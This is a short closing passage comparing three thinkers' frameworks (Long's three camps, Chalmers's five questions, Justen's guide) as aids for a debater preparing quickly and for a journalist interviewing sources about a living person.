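For someone with five minutes before a televised debate, Long's three camps are more useful than Chalmers's five questions, because they explain why two speakers on the same team contradict each other. A journalist writing about a living person has more time and can do more damage. Justen's guide would help that journalist find people from several groups to interview, and Chalmers's questions would be good to ask them.
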